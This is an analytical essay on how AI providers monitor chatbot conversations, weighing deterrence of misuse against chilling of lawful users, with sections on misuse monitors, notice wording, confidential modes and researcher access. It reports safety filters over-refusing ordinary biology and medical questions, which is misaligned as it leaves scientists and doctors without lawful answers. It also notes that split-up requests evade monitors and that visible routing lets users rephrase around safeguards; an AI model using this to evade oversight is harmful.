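Suppose that in one year the number of users grows by half, better software triples the share of misuse attempts it detects, and a frightening news story cuts the share of users who attempt misuse by a fifth. Reports would then rise by a factor of 3.6 (1.5 × 3 × 0.8), compared with 4.5 without the news story. An outsider who sees only the published total couldn't tell that deterrence had prevented a fifth of attempts.

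Most of the 79-fold rise must come from better detection, changes in what OpenAI reports, or new features that gave people more ways to upload or create images. User growth can't explain that much of it, because ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users before 2024. The 69 per cent rise is small enough that user growth alone might account for much of it.

The last term in the formula also varies. According to the notes to OpenAI's 2025 figures, the company may file several reports on one user or image, and it files supplementary reports in serious cases. A report can contain several images, yet in the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 371 more reports than pieces of content, so at least 371 reports contained no content. The number of reports therefore doesn't show how many users or images were reported.

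The number of government demands for user data depends even less on what offenders do, because it reflects how often investigators think to ask. The total grew from 309 to 794 in half a year, as one would expect when detectives are learning that suspects talk to chatbots. According to its report for the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 demands for content and handed over content from 84 accounts in response to 62 of them. It also disclosed data in one of ten emergencies. These figures leave out American national security demands, which the law allows OpenAI to publish only as a range, in this case 0 to 249.

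O'Leary writes that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. Even with only 200 million users, the 84 accounts are fewer than one in two million. That should reassure most people with lawful questions, but it should reassure people less if they have a particular reason to expect an investigation.

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals comes from a post it published on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that it gave no baseline. Deterrence depends on the share of dangerous users whom OpenAI refers. Two hundred referrals would be one in ten if 2,000 people made serious threats that quarter, but one in a thousand if 200,000 did. OpenAI hasn't published the number of threats it found, and can't know how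 many it missed.

OpenAI plans to publish a regular Community Safety Report from early 2027, which will at least provide figures over time. But if the figures begin after the change in the referral threshold, they can't be used to measure the effect of that change, and any later change in the criteria will affect them too.

Staffing also limits the number of referrals. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. OpenAI could double its referrals by hiring more reviewers, even if users typed the same things. Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, but according to Tom's Hardware it leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative. A report like that would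 not have included the Florida woman's case.

### Where offenders go instead

Both companies publish reports on offenders they have caught, which are the best public evidence of displacement between AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that offenders seldom limit themselves to one platform and may use different models for different parts of a job. In its clearest example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The progress reports also described the operators running other models, especially Chinese ones, on their own computers.

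The user took this work elsewhere because of the refusal, and fear of monitoring seems to have played no part. The user kept pasting internal reports into a service run by an American company that may read what people type. Someone who works with the police in China has little to fear from a police referral in the United States. Some scammers in Cambodia seemed just as unconcerned, and a few gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. In both cases, the companies could punish users only by closing their accounts.

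Offenders also open fake accounts or use somebody else's. Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI firms of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Mass Data Theft via Fake Accounts* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. Until Anthropic discovered the theft, any ban would have applied to the victim.

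Anthropic found almost no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026. But it launched Fable to the public only in June 2026, so people had little opportunity to misuse it for most of that period. The low number of cases is therefore weak evidence that stronger safeguards on these models deterred offenders or drove them to the company's weaker ones.

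These reports leave out users whom monitoring deterred and those careful enough to escape detection. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Both routes leave a provider with little to act on, because an open model can run without any provider and a reseller's customers don't deal with the company directly.

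The rise is consistent with displacement, but it doesn't prove that monitoring made anyone switch models. The agency emphasises low cost and easy availability, which would attract attackers even if no company read any conversations. Some of them may never have had an account with a big provider. Establishing displacement would require knowing which model these people used before, and that is as hard to find out here as it was for the visitors who disappeared from booter sites.

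Attackers can also still be detected after they leave a provider. The NCSC found that the new tools are noisy, so the targets of an attack can easily detect them, at least for now. Victims of attacks on computers can therefore see some of the activity that the AI company no longer sees, but nobody can do this when the offence is a better-written fraudulent letter to a pensioner.

### When monitoring made the news

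Four developments could have changed behaviour by drawing public attention to monitoring. The first was OpenAI's confirmation that staff review threats to others and may refer them to the police, which was covered in many articles, including CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. The next three were Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, the arrests that made news from August to October, and OpenAI's post of 30 October.

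These events gave the public different information. The first reports on Tumbler Ridge, in February, showed that OpenAI's staff read violent conversations, and that they had read the shooter's and not called the police. That should have raised people's estimate of the chance that someone reads their chats and lowered their estimate of the chance of arrest. The arrests should have raised both estimates. If fear of exposure is what chills lawful users and fear of arrest is what deters offenders, the February reports could have chilled lawful use without deterring anyone.

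Some coverage also combined a threat with a reassurance. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI as saying that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect people's privacy. This matters greatly to someone who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot because they fear what a therapist would do. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought that OpenAI was referring such cases.

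An interrupted time series around these dates would have problems that the Snowden studies did not. The analyst's case was in the news in mid-August, the Brazilian one in mid-September and the Florida woman's in early October, so four stories, counting OpenAI's post, appeared within eleven weeks. If each story's effect lasts a month, the effects overlap. Students also return to their studies in the same weeks, which changes the mix of questions.

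OpenAI's own changes to ChatGPT would make it even harder to tell why people's questions change. On 30 October, the company announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and would become more guarded after warning signs in recent chats. It also said it was working on stricter limits for users it believes to be under 18, even without such signs. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported the new limits together with the plan for a Community Safety Report. If questions about mass shootings fall this winter, some people will have stopped asking because they are afraid, and others, including historians and worried parents, because ChatGPT no longer gives them a useful answer.

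## What a provider's monitoring notice should say

AI companies have to word their notices now, before anyone has measured how the wording affects users. Results from other settings can at least show how many people each choice might affect. The calculation below uses two effect sizes from earlier studies, and the other figures are invented.

### A million users and two ways to warn them

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and 1,000 of them intend to misuse it. Of the other 999,000, 5 per cent (49,950 people) have a sensitive but lawful question, like the mother who found extremist symbols in her son's notebook. The company can publish a general notice, which everyone reads, or show a point-of-use warning only when its software flags a request.

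If the general notice stops 17 per cent of misusers, the gap between warned and unwarned men in the image-sharing trial, it deters 170 people. If it also stops 5 per cent of people with sensitive lawful questions, about as much as American searches for government-sensitive terms fell after the Snowden disclosures, it chills about 2,500 people, or roughly 15 for each misuser deterred.

If the software flags 90 per cent of misusers and 1 per cent of lawful users, the point-of-use warning reaches 900 misusers and 9,990 lawful users. Of the misusers, 17 per cent, or 153, give up. About 500 of the lawful users give up if they react as mildly as the American searchers did, and about 1,700 if they react as strongly as the misusers.

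| | General notice | Warning, 5% of wrongly flagged users give up | Warning, 17% give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers deterred | 170 | 153 | 153 |
| Lawful users chilled | 2,500 | 500 | 1,700 |
| Chilled for each one deterred | 15 | 3 | 11 |

The point-of-use warning looks better, but the borrowed figures are a poor fit for the general notice. The 17 per cent comes from a full-screen warning that men saw at the moment they acted, and the 5 per cent followed months of headlines. A paragraph in the terms of use would probably have a much smaller effect on both misuse and legitimate use. If both effects were a tenth as large, the notice would deter 17 people and chill 250, which is the same ratio, but nobody knows whether they would shrink by the same proportion.

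The 17 per cent may also be too low. Only 60 per cent of the unwarned men tried to enter the site, so the warning stopped 28 per cent of those who would otherwise have gone ahead (17 of every 60). If all 1,000 misusers would go ahead without the notice, it deters 283 of them and the ratio falls to about nine.

Lawful users, however, may react more strongly than the table allows for. The message that police may trace IP addresses turned an extra 22 per cent of men away from legal pornography. At that rate, the point-of-use warning would deter about 2,200 people from lawful use.

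False positives will fall unevenly on lawful users. If all 9,990 went to people with sensitive questions, a fifth of that group would see a warning. Only 900 of the 10,890 people who see a warning intend misuse, so 11 in 12 of the people its writer is addressing are innocent.

### Why 15 to 1 does not settle the matter

The ratio treats a fraud on a pensioner and an idle question about a drug as equal. It also assumes that everyone who leaves the chatbot gives up entirely. With those assumptions removed, the notice does more good than harm if

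D × (1 − m) × H > L × (1 − a) × V

D is the number of misusers who leave, m is the share of them who do the same thing elsewhere, and H is the average harm of the act. L is the number of lawful users who leave, a is the share who find their answer elsewhere, and V is the average loss to someone who doesn't.

Suppose half of the 170 misusers move to another tool, while four in five of the 2,500 lawful users get a good answer from a library or a helpline. The notice then prevents 85 acts of misuse and leaves 500 lawful questions unanswered, or about six for each act prevented. If nine in ten misusers move and only one in five lawful users finds an answer, it prevents 17 acts and leaves 2,000 questions unanswered, or about 118 for each act. No one has measured either share for an AI service.

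Severity can change the conclusion just as much. If the 85 acts were frauds of £5,000 each, the notice would prevent £425,000 of losses, or £850 for each lost question. That is more than most passing questions are worth to the person asking, but far less than an answer is worth to someone with chest pain who has nobody else to ask. For people planning violence, H can be negative, because they are harder to find if the notice stops them from asking.

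These quantities differ by subject, which is an argument for point-of-use warnings. Few people have a lawful reason to request a message that poses as a bank and asks for a customer's password, but many have a lawful reason to ask about extremist symbols. A company can attach a warning to only the first kind of request, whereas a general notice covers both.

### How often software flags the wrong person

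In my illustration, the software catches 90 per cent of misusers and flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which published tests suggest is optimistic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of a monitor, a second AI system that reads a conversation and scores how suspicious it is. In some conversations, the user had split a harmful goal into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests. When set to flag at most 10 per cent of the harmless conversations, most monitors caught between 78 and 96 per cent of the harmful ones.

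If the software wrongly flagged 10 per cent of lawful users, the imaginary company would warn 99,900 of them, and between 5,000 and 17,000 would give up, compared with 2,500 under the general notice. The point-of-use warning keeps its better ratio only if the software wrongly flags fewer than 4.5 per cent of lawful users, or fewer than 1.3 per cent if the wrongly flagged users react as strongly as misusers do.

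The test was harder than real use because its harmless conversations were counterparts of harmful ones, while most real conversations are about things like recipes and spreadsheets. But nobody in the test was trying to fool the monitor, which made it easier. All the replies also came from one AI model. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating their accuracy figures as evidence that such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

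Pramod and colleagues also took harmful conversations and changed the ending so that the AI refused before doing anything harmful. Monitors that judged the AI's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these on most of the models tested. They count those flags as errors because no harm followed. A company looking for dangerous people might disagree, because a refused request for a phishing email is still evidence about the person who asked. Either way, an employee may still read the conversation of someone who asks a clumsy question, gets a refusal and drops the subject, and few users would guess that.

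Warnings can also come at the wrong time. With the split-up requests, even the best monitor in the main test raised its first flag between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only about half the cases. In most of the other cases, it raised the flag before the first harmful step, when the user's requests could still have come from anyone.

Companies can get better figures from their own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports refusal rates for four versions of a safety classifier, each measured in the first week after that version went live. A refusal rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so someone still has to read a sample to separate them.

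An average can also hide which users the mistakes affect most. Tech Jack Solutions reports early company figures showing that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the safeguards passed fewer than 5 per cent of sessions to a weaker model. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent in independent tests that counted refusals as wrong answers. The safeguards apparently blocked about two in five of those questions. They would affect a chemistry student much more often than someone planning a holiday.

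A user's chance of being falsely flagged by the software also grows with each conversation. Someone who has 30 conversations a month, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one in that month.

### Where to put the message and what to stress

The evidence of immediate deterrence comes from messages at the point of use, such as the warnings to Australian men and the adverts against booters. Messages that resemble a general notice had less effect. The banner on hacked computers shortened visits without preventing them, and the Swiss notification about data use had no significant effect on how surveilled its readers felt.

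How far this carries over depends on what the misuser would lose by stopping. A schoolboy about to type a threat as a joke has as little at stake as the Australian men, and a warning may well stop him. A fraudster halfway through a profitable scheme has more to lose, like the intruders. Penney's survey suggests that a threat addressed to lawful users personally chills them more than a general one, so a company should show point-of-use warnings only on subjects where its software makes few mistakes.

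The notice can stress detection, illegality or help. In the Australian trials involving "barely legal" pornography, all three messages worked about equally well, as far as groups of that size could show. If that holds for chatbots, a company should choose the message that does the least harm to innocent readers.

Detection is probably the worst choice on that measure. In Stoycheff's experiment, a privacy policy that mentioned tracking chilled political expression, but one that mentioned content moderation did not. Stating the law accuses nobody, and an offer of help can be useful even when the flag is a mistake. The mother would lose nothing by reading about a helpline for parents who fear that a child is being drawn into extremism, and she might get a better answer there.

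Offers of help and legal information are unlikely to deter fraudsters, however. The trials offered help to men who might have been worried about their own sexual interests, and it is hard to think what help a fraudster would want. The booter adverts probably worked by correcting a mistake about the law, but someone who poses as a bank to defraud pensioners already knows it is a crime. That leaves the chance of being caught, and losing an account is too small a penalty for that to deter him.

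### How much to reveal about triggers and referrals

Many companies tell users only that staff "may" review conversations. Schauer's and Penney's theories both predict that this vagueness discourages legitimate use. The evidence is thin, since no experiment seems to have compared a vague notice with a specific one on the same service. A general promise of confidentiality didn't make Karpa's Kazakh respondents more willing to answer, but he did not test a promise about particular consequences.

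Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* explains that American law lets a company disclose a conversation to the police if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to. So in the United States each company sets its own rule for reporting threats, and users can learn that rule only from the company. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to tell the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

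One objection to specific rules is that they show offenders where the limits are. If a company announced that it reports only plans with a named target and a date, a person with such a plan could avoid mentioning either.

Lawful users and offenders mostly need different information, though. The mother wants to know what happens after a flag, while the offender wants to know what triggers one. A company can publish what happens after a flag and withhold what triggers it, including its thresholds and the phrases its software looks for. The two kinds of information overlap in the standard for police referral. A company can reduce that overlap by describing the danger that would make it call the police without disclosing the evidence it needs.

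Some information about triggers gets out anyway. Since 11 June 2026, Fable users have been able to see when the safeguards send their request to a weaker model. Some developers had complained that the classifier caught routine questions about configuring systems, and developers can now see why an answer got worse. But someone trying to get round the safeguards can also use this information to rephrase a request until it is no longer sent to the weaker model.

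Enforcement counts raise the same difficulty. OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about one per million users if it has 200 million users, which is a low estimate. At that rate, the imaginary company would refer one person a quarter. Even if that person were always one of the 1,000 misusers, each misuser's risk would be only 0.1 per cent a quarter. This should reassure the mother, but it should also reassure a fraudster who would accept a 10 per cent risk.

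Published counts may not change many minds in either group. Kleck interviewed people and found no relationship between their beliefs about arrest and the actual arrest rates where they lived. The main use of published counts is to let outsiders check the company, and the number of referrals alone is not enough for that. Christakis writes that the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. A useful report would include the number of conversations the software flagged, the number that staff read, the number of accounts the company closed and later restored, and the number of referrals the police found to be groundless.

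A legal duty to publish or report also needs care. LawAI points out that if companies must report only the problems they discover, some may choose not to look for any.

### Whether users should know at all

A provider has some reason to say as little as possible about monitoring. People who think nobody is reading will tell a chatbot what they plan to do, as the Florida analyst did, and those who learn otherwise may become harder to find. Staying silent also avoids chilling the 2,500 people in the illustration.

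But a provider that keeps monitoring secret gives up any deterrence, and users tend to find out from the news anyway, without the provider's explanation of the monitoring's limits. The survey by Tran and colleagues suggests that users also resent not having been told.

The 2,500 are also a poor argument for secrecy because their loss comes from the monitoring as well as the notice. The woman in Tennessee who decided not to ask Copilot about miscarriage had a reason to be careful. If she had never heard that the authorities could obtain her chats, she would have typed the question and taken the risk without knowing it. A company that finds the number too high can store less, read less or refer fewer people to the police.

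This argument is weaker for people whose fear far exceeds their risk, because they give up a useful answer and gain almost no safety. An honest notice should therefore state how likely the risk is, as well as that it exists.

Whether or not a notice deters misuse, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to tell people why they process personal data and what kinds of recipient get it. Telling users doesn't relieve a company of its other duties. Christakis cites the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, for the principle that there should be "no risk transfer" to users. So Google remains responsible for protecting what people type into Gemini, despite the warning it gives them there.

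American users depend on a patchwork of state laws. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined 28 privacy documents from six American AI companies and found that they lacked essential information. Such policies are also hard to read, so they can satisfy a company's lawyers and still leave its users uninformed.

Christakis recommends a standard notice inside the chat window. Where feasible, he also wants companies to tell users when a conversation has gone to a human reviewer, or give them a log of who has had access. A mother who learned that a reviewer had read her question and done nothing would have good evidence that asking was safe, but a fraudster would learn which of his requests had attracted attention. Someone dangerous might act sooner if told of a review, so a company would have to delay the notification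 whenever it was considering a police referral.

### A draft

Based on these arguments, a general notice might read as follows. The figures are invented, and a company could publish the notice only if every sentence were true of its own practice.

> Software checks conversations for signs of serious harm. If it flags yours, our staff may read it, even if the chatbot refused your request. We may close your account. We contact the police if we believe someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and the law requires us to report sexual images of children. We don't report people for asking about crime, drugs, abortion, extremism or their own mental health. A court can order us to hand over chats we still have. We delete chats 30 days after you delete them. Last quarter our staff read 40 in every 100,000 conversations, and we reported one user in a million to the police.

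The notice includes the sentence about courts because a promise about police referral would not reassure people worried about a custody dispute or a prosecution. The list of subjects is the riskiest part, because a user might mention abortion and a threat to a doctor in the same conversation. The promise therefore covers only asking about a subject.

A point-of-use warning can be much shorter. For a request to write to customers in a bank's name, the company might use this:

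> Pretending to be a bank to get someone's money or password is fraud. If you received a message like this, you can paste it here to check whether it is genuine.

Most innocent people who trigger that warning will be checking a suspicious message or preparing staff training, and its second sentence gives those checking a message a way to continue. The warning doesn't mention monitoring because the general notice already covers it. It is unknown whether the warning would deter fewer fraudsters than a threat of prosecution.

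### Conversations that the company can't read

Users have to take the promises in any notice on trust, and temporary chats don't change this much. They keep a conversation out of the user's history, but the company still receives it in readable form. OpenAI keeps such chats for up to 30 days so it can check them for misuse.

Christakis proposes a stronger option called Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of the service for subjects such as health. The company would not use these conversations for training or advertising, would delete them quickly, and would keep any stored health profile separate from the rest of the service. Staff would read the conversations only in exceptional cases, under written criteria, and would leave a record of doing so. Encryption and access controls would back up the rules.

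People could use such a mode to hide abuse, so Christakis would limit it to its subject and keep a few automated checks, such as one for imminent self-harm. The subject limit should make fraud harder, since a chatbot that discusses only health is of little use for writing scam messages to pensioners. But it would also exclude the mother, whose question about extremist symbols is not about health.

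Meta went further in May 2026, when it announced Incognito Chat, a mode of its AI assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how it works. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks that Meta's server is running the code Meta has published. The phone then encrypts the question and sends it through a relay run by another company, which can tell who is asking but can't read the question. A sealed-off part of Meta's server decrypts the question, returns an encrypted answer and erases both. Outside auditors found eight serious flaws, which Meta fixed before launch. The protection still depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have broken into similar hardware before.

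The software inside the sealed area can still refuse requests, suggest a crisis line and temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get round the rules. It could presumably show a point-of-use warning as well. But nobody at Meta learns of this, so Meta can't refer anyone to the police unless a user reports the conversation. The system also doesn't retain conversations, so it can't detect a harmful project spread over several days.

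How much detection the company loses depends on who moves to the confidential mode. People who type threats as if into a diary may not bother. The people most likely to move are those who respond to risk, including the 170 misusers whom the general notice deters in the illustration. If the same company offers a chat that it can't read, its notice gives them a reason to use it. If half of them switch instead of giving up, the notice deters only 85, and the company can't see the chats of the other 85, who would have been deterred without the confidential mode.

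In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz thinks Meta was right to accept less human review in return for confidentiality. Christakis also supports confidential modes, but concedes that a company can't step in to prevent harm if it can't see the conversation.

The benefit to lawful users is also uncertain. The digital rights group EFF argues that without privacy protections, people would be discouraged from using AI to learn and seek help, but it offers no measurements. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45 per cent of American adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information. The survey shows demand for confidentiality, but not that people would ask more questions if they had it.

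Many people may never turn on a confidential chat. When Meta withdrew optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages, also in May 2026, it said very few people had used it, though some observers suspected pressure from the police and child-safety groups. If a confidential chat were equally unpopular, it would protect few of the 49,950 people with sensitive questions, and a high share of its users might have something to hide.

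OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for business customers that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of the problem. The customer can see the full alert, investigate it and choose whether to share the conversation, for example to appeal. Anthropic offers eligible businesses a temporary option to use its Fable models without data storage, but its real-time classifiers still check all their traffic.

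This arrangement works because a business can investigate its own employees. A person chatting at home has no employer to do that. If OpenAI's staff received only the alert "violence, severe", they would have to ignore it or close the account without knowing what the person had typed, and they would have little to give the police.

Companies have a legal reason to prefer chats they can't read, because the lawsuits against them depend on what they knew or should have known. Christakis and Swire note that a company with no record of a conversation faces much less legal risk, although plaintiffs could still argue that it should have designed the product better.

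Van Dort wants companies to report serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. Her model is the American law on child sexual abuse material, which requires companies to report what they know about but not to search for it. A similar law on threats would spare reviewers some hard decisions, but it could also strengthen companies' incentive to offer conversations they can know nothing about.

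## What monitoring costs researchers, and how they could test its effects

A biologist designing an antivenom, an analyst taking apart malware and a historian of extremist recruitment all type requests that a classifier may mistake for misuse. Monitoring can keep them from getting a lawful answer, either because the software blocks the request or because they fear a block or a ban and don't make it. Recent tests measure the blocking fairly well, at least in biology and medicine, but the evidence on fear is older and informal.

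### Requests that the software blocks

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used 61 ordinary tasks from published biology and 46 new ones that hid a real hazard in an attached file. One of the ordinary tasks asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a developer of antivenom might. Every task was run three times on 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that lets it work as an agent. The combinations refused 7 to 74 per cent of the ordinary tasks and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the ordinary tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

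Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had reasoned about the task. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the ordinary tasks and the model declined another 4 per cent. The combinations that refused many ordinary tasks also refused many hazardous ones, as expected if the filter reacts to words like "pathogen". The ordinary tasks tend to contain such words, so the 74 per cent figure does not measure the share of a typical biologist's requests that a filter would block.

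Medical exam questions are a fairer sample of everyday work. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested models on several thousand of them in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 refused 17 per cent of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, 20 per cent of questions about research abstracts and 99.4 per cent of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 per cent of the questions in any text-only set. But the published totals imply that Fable 5 refused none of the questions in the two radiology sets.

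When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the refused rare-disease cases more neutrally, Fable still refused 91 per cent of them. They think the type of disease matters most, because cases of inherited metabolic disorders were refused most often. They present their breakdown by disease type as the result of the original wording, but its figures add up to 1,011 refusals, the total for the reworded cases. Under the original wording, Fable refused almost every case, whatever the disease.

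Unlike a silent flag, a block also shows the user that software classified the question as suspicious. A doctor whose question is blocked may wonder who else will see it. Nobody seems to have measured whether she then asks fewer questions. She may simply switch models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models refuse harmless science while others freely give out high-risk information, so switching could take a careful researcher to a provider with weaker safeguards.

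### Bans, and the subjects researchers avoid

People who test AI models for safety flaws risk losing their accounts, because their work consists of trying to make a model misbehave. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the terms of most large providers prohibited such tests, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced other people's work, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

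The chilling effects Longpre and colleagues described also include researchers choosing tamer subjects, such as flaws in text instead of more provocative images, and showing sensitive findings only to close contacts. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 co-authors and their colleagues, who had an interest in changing the rules and so may have overstated the problem. But it also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. Nobody appears to have published a proper survey since, or a count of how often providers ban researchers, so it is unclear whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

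### What became of the safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In the legal half, a company would promise not to sue researchers who tested its models in good faith, reported what they found and respected other users' privacy. In the technical half, it would promise not to close their accounts, or at least to offer an appeal that outsiders could inspect. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that a company could not favour researchers it liked.

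One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. They reply that the protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer could judge afterwards. Someone who broke the law or kept a dangerous flaw secret would get no protection. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a company has to decide whether to ban a user before it knows what they will do with the AI's answer.

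Companies have adopted some of the proposed legal protections. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed stress tests but made no explicit legal promise, according to the blog version, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that still no major developer offered researchers comprehensive protection.

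In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward schemes for people who report software flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies adopting it commit to refrain from legal action against researchers and to support those sued by third parties. These commitments cover lawsuits, but the researchers in the 2024 proposal had mostly lost accounts. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programmes.

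Since March 2026, OpenAI (2026) has paid outsiders for reports of certain safety problems, including ways of evading a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did to keep using ChatGPT. The scheme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), which OpenAI tests in private campaigns. Applicants to the biology campaign give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. They are allowed to test the model, but the agreement limits what they can publish, so the campaign is a poor substitute for the independence that the proposal was meant to protect.

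### Showing a passport to get fewer blocks

Providers have gone further with verified access, relaxing safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Unlike the safe harbour, which would protect anyone who behaved properly, verified access depends on who the person is.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is the most detailed example. By default, Anthropic blocks security work that has both defensive and criminal uses, such as exploiting a software flaw. Since October 2026, approved users have had three levels of access, which cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

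| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Testing power grids or bank transfer systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

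Established security firms gain most. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates and a recent reference or report. A large company can submit its annual report. But the lowest level is fairly open. Helton reports in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that he was approved a few days after a block sent him to an earlier version of the programme. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) claims that only large corporations get unfiltered models, which fits the higher levels but is too strong for cybersecurity as a whole.

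Students on the free plan can't apply, and an independent researcher who writes attack code can't get permission for it, however good her record. People in poorer countries can apply on the same terms, but a paid plan or professional certificate costs them a larger share of their income. The programme covers only security work, so it doesn't help the historian of extremism.

Identity checks also end anonymity. An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic requires data to be stored so that it can watch for misuse. This strengthens deterrence considerably, because a verified user knows that the company can identify him and that misuse would put his professional reputation at risk as well as his account.

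The same link can chill a lawful researcher, such as one who studies her own government's hacking and fears it will demand her records. Large organisations are better placed here too, because those that already have an exemption from data storage for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, an option individuals don't have. Rare misuse among verified users would not show that verification deters it, because people planning a crime are unlikely to submit their passports.

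### Studying misuse without reading the chats

Researchers who want to know how people misuse chatbots need conversations, and providers hold nearly all of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, lists how their models are used after release among the subjects they disclose least about. The developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But if providers gave outsiders the logs, more strangers would read them, adding to the surveillance whose effects the researchers want to measure.

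Grouped analysis is a compromise in which analysts see only groups of similar conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's version. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short description of the request, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model gives each group a title and summary, and a final check removes any summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system sorted them into the right categories 94 per cent of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

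In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use the system, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

This made mistakes hard to catch. The teams first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groups when run on real Claude conversations. According to the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic dropped one question from the Oxford study for this reason. The appendix also warns that the model's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". If a researcher asks the model to name a problem in every conversation,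 it will always name one.

The system has more basic limits for research on misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish what users intend or what they do afterwards, and that it misses rare behaviour. A single person planning an attack would not form a group large enough to appear. Anthropic also withheld or altered the groups that showed how users got around its safeguards. These were less than 5 per cent of the total, but they would have been of most interest to researchers studying evasion.

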